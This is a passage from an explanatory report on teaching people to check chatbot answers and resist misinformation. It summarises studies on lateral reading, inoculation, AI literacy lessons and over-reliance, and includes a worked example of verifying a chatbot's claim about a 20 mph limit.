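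Students can learn a technique for checking sources and still misjudge their credibility. In *Judging a text by its author*, Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025) pooled 64 studies of lessons in lateral reading and three related methods, with 17,120 participants. On average, the lessons improved students' search behaviour by 0.51 standard deviations but their judgements of credibility by only 0.29. The smaller gain would put an average student ahead of about 61% of an untaught class.

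Lateral reading had the largest overall effect (0.55, compared with 0.42 for all four methods together), though its lead over the others could be due to chance. Results varied so much that a new course could plausibly have no effect, or a small negative one. The pooled figures also don't show whether people became better at judging information or more suspicious of it.

Lateral reading is harder with a chatbot. A search for "ChatGPT" will show that it makes mistakes, but not whether a particular answer contains one. The reader has to check individual claims and investigate any pages the answer cites. Even a reliable page may not contain what the chatbot attributes to it. A search for other opinions may also bring up an AI summary first, so the reader has to scroll past it to pages that people wrote.

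Teachers can already find lessons on checking AI output. Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?* is a 60-minute class on applying lateral reading to AI answers. In Common Sense's *How to SIFT with AI*, students investigate an AI-written article with realistic-looking citations. Both are lesson plans rather than trials, and the classroom trial by Wineburg and colleagues predates ChatGPT.

### Checking one answer

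Suppose the resident from the speed-limit example asks a chatbot whether a 20 mph limit would make local streets safer. It says yes, because a university evaluation found that injuries fell by 40% after a neighbouring city introduced one, and bus journeys took only 30 seconds longer. It gives two links.

The resident splits the answer into claims that could each be true or false separately, including the one implied by "yes", and checks the injuries first because they matter most. The first link leads to a campaign group's page, which repeats the 40% figure. The resident searches for the group's name and finds that it lobbies for lower speed limits. The figure could still be right, but the group's lobbying is a good reason to find the evaluation itself.

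In the evaluation, injuries fell from 50 to 30 a year on streets with the new limit, and from 50 to 40 on similar streets without it. Without the limit, the first group of streets would probably also have had about 40 injuries instead of 30, so the limit may have reduced injuries by about a quarter.

| Claim in the chatbot's answer | What the resident finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A university evaluated the limit | The evaluation exists | Accept |
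| Injuries fell by 40% | The figure is correct, but injuries also fell by 20% elsewhere | Accept, with the comparison |
| The limit would make local streets safer | It probably helped in one city, whose streets may be different | Treat as likely, not certain |
| Bus journeys took 30 seconds longer | The second link is a timetable that doesn't mention the limit, and a search finds nothing | Suspend judgement |

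A suspicious reader who discovered the campaign group might have dismissed the whole answer, rejecting a correct figure and a sound study along with the unsupported claim about buses.

### Practice with weakened tricks

Inoculation prepares people before they meet a misleading claim. It warns them that someone may try to manipulate them, shows them a weakened example of the trick and explains what is wrong with it. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in 1961 by analogy with vaccination.

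*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people on how long the protection lasts. Some participants got a reminder after eight or nine days. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Type of inoculation | Immediately | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a reminder |
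|---|---|---|---|
| Text about the scientific consensus on climate change | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game about six manipulation techniques | 0.78 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.44 |

For the video figure with a reminder, the reminder was a second video that refreshed people's memory of the technique. Another reminder video, which stressed the threat of misinformation without repeating the lesson, did little. Maertens and colleagues conclude that people lose protection mainly because they forget what they learned. The evidence on how long the videos work is inconsistent. The researchers write in their discussion that the videos' effect lost significance within two weeks without a reminder, but they still found an effect after 29 days in their last experiment.

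The three effects are not directly comparable. The text experiment measured what people believed about climate scientists after seeing a misleading petition. The game experiment measured how reliable people found misleading posts, so greater suspicion of all posts would also have counted as success. Only the video experiments measured whether people could tell manipulative posts from neutral ones.

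Researchers have argued for years about whether inoculation improves discernment or just makes people call more things false. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, cite a reanalysis which found that inoculation games made people more sceptical but no better at telling true information from false. But Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis, which covered only eight studies. However, two of Simchon's co-authors also worked on Maertens's experiments, so confirmation from researchers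 who don't develop such training would be valuable.

Guo and colleagues tested a related kind of training on false claims written by AI. They taught some of the 749 participants about 13 groups of persuasion strategies, such as appeals to fear or authority. One version of the lesson added that a persuasive claim isn't necessarily false. People who got this version were no more suspicious of true claims than people who got no lesson. Their discernment was 0.23 points higher on a seven-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance. On claims about unfamiliar topics, the gain was 0.42 points and less likely to be due to chance.

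Even this training would help little with many ordinary AI errors. The chatbot's claim about bus journeys contains no fear, conspiracy or emotional language, so a reader looking for those would find nothing wrong. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes giving people direct experience of how AI fails, instead of only telling them about it. This adaptation is sensible but still needs a trial.

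### Lessons about how AI goes wrong

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a simple AI literacy lesson. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read either a general introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it. The students then solved eight mathematical puzzles using ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong.

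People who had read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. But they accepted only 63% of the right ones, compared with 81%. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 14 points for those who had read the longer text and 25 for the other group, which suggests that the longer text made people more suspicious but worse at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

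This drawback would be greater with a more accurate chatbot. If 90 of 100 suggestions were right and students behaved the same way, those who had read the longer text would reject about 16 more right answers and accept about one fewer wrong one. However, the experiment was very small, and it counted anyone who preferred to solve a puzzle alone as rejecting the suggestion, though some of those students may only have wanted to check it.

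TRR 318, a German research centre, describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with the help of an AI whose advice got worse over time. Urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

A longer lesson with practice had more encouraging results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), 76 French pupils aged 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop where they learned why chatbots make mistakes, then practised judging answers and improving questions. Two days later, they and 40 other pupils solved science problems with a chatbot. For each problem, the researchers suggested a question to ask the chatbot, but half of these questions left out important information and tended to produce poor answers.

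| Pupils' behaviour | With workshop | Without workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used the suggested question when it was good | 74% | 79% |
| Used the suggested question when it was poor | 52% | 67% |
| Asked a follow-up after using a poor question | 59% | 28% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The pupils from the workshop were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. This looks more like discernment than general suspicion, since they used the good questions almost as often as the other pupils did. But Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable, not at random, and left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. The workshop pupils who remained may have been keener or better at science from the start. The study also didn't test whether pupils would check facts against outside sources.

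It did show why a questionnaire is a poor way to evaluate such courses. Pupils' ratings of their own thinking habits and familiarity with AI did not predict how well they did. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played a language model's training later reported higher AI literacy than a comparison group, but trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which AI-literate users of ChatGPT overestimated their performance more than others did. In the student survey by Choudhuri and colleagues, experience with AI offered no clear protection either.

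A different approach is to teach people which questions to be careful with. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues randomly assigned Australian adults without a university education to see an animation, a set of images or neither. The animation and the images both made people less willing to ask ChatGPT higher-risk health questions, but not lower-risk ones. That distinction is useful, although the trial measured people's intentions rather than their behaviour.

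Too much suspicion can also be a problem outside experiments. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) examined 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT for quizzes. In 46 of them, students ignored a correct suggestion and got the answer wrong. This was more common than following an incorrect suggestion. It doesn't prove that the students were too suspicious in general, because an AI that is usually right gives people more chances to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice.

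### Answering first, and exams without AI

Another common recommendation is to form an answer before consulting AI. A tenant who has estimated the new rent at about £950 is more likely to question a chatbot's figure of £1,000. Requiring people to answer first was one of the designs that reduced over-reliance in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues.

But participants in experiments by Jones and colleagues always answered first, and a wrong chatbot still talked many of them out of correct answers they felt sure of. It may help if people also write down their reasons, so they can compare them with the chatbot's argument. Zahra proposes a course in which students bring their own position to a chatbot and ask it to challenge them. In one assignment of this kind, students seemed to use most of the 57 messages to test ideas rather than ask for corrections, but nobody formally classified the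 messages or tested what the students had learned.

Some universities have returned to handwritten exams and essays written in class. EDUCAUSE Review's *The Paradox of AI Assistance* (2025), an essay by a student, also describes teachers who ask students to disclose their AI use or who inspect a document's revision history. An exam without AI tests unaided performance, while disclosure and revision histories mainly help teachers find out who wrote the work.

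An exam in algebra or history doesn't show whether a student can check a chatbot's answers. To test that, a teacher could hand out an AI-written answer containing known errors and let students use the web but not a chatbot. The marking should reward students for telling right claims from wrong ones. For example, the score could be the share of wrong claims a student rejects minus the share of right claims they reject, so that a student who rejects everything scores zero.

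### Who checks at work, and who checks themselves

The same EDUCAUSE essay describes a friend of the author who used ChatGPT to find court cases for a law review article. The cases did not exist, but an editor looked them up and caught the error before publication. An employer could avoid relying on such luck by naming someone other than the writer who must open every cited source before a document goes out.

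Such a rule needs to define what counts as checking and allow time for it. Otherwise reviewers may sign after only glancing at the page, much as the operators in Bainbridge's account kept a log without noticing what they wrote. Employers could test the rule by planting a few errors and counting how many the reviewer catches. They could also set a minimum amount of work without AI, similar to the practice requirements for pilots. None of the trials described here tested these proposals.

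People can try to monitor their own reliance on AI. Users of PAUSE, a free web tool built by Alam, report how often they have handed over various kinds of thinking to AI in the past two weeks, and try to find the main flaw in a short research claim. They then get separate scores from 0 to 100 for reasoning, creativity, learning and communication, with higher scores meaning more offloading. Alam states that there is no evidence that PAUSE is reliable or valid, and chose the boundaries between "mild", "moderate" and "strong" for legibility. The scores may prompt reflection, but they can't show whether a user's thinking has got worse.

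People have some insight into their own habits. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found a correlation of 0.355 between how much students thought they had over-relied on a chatbot and how much they actually had, which explains only about 13% of the variation. Users who check their own reliance also can't count the wrong answers they never noticed.

### When checking isn't worth the trouble

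Most people know that AI makes mistakes, but they may not have time to check an answer, or a reason to doubt one that looks fine. Spending five minutes checking each of 20 answers would take 100 minutes a week, which few people would give up voluntarily.

Teaching can reduce the time that checking takes. Fendt and colleagues say that an experienced lateral reader can arguably check a source in a minute. Teaching can also help people decide what to check. Recent events, local facts, exact figures and quotations deserve more attention, especially before a decision that would be hard to reverse. If three of the 20 answers warrant a check and each check takes two minutes, the total is six minutes a week. Errors in the other 17 would still get through, but they should do less harm.

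In experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback made participants warier of a bad adviser, and a course can also provide this kind of feedback. A teacher can give students 20 AI answers, ask them to accept or reject each one, and tell them straight away how they did. The set should include plenty of correct answers, or students will learn that rejecting everything works.

Motivation is harder to teach. In experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, even paying people did little to make them say "I don't know". Schools can give marks for good checking and employers can make it part of the job, but someone using a chatbot at home has neither incentive.

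Better design is likely to help that person more than another lesson would. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research in which sources helped people accept right suggestions and reject wrong ones, whereas explanations increased trust in both. But even with a link to the exact passage, the resident would need to know to ask what had happened on streets without the limit.
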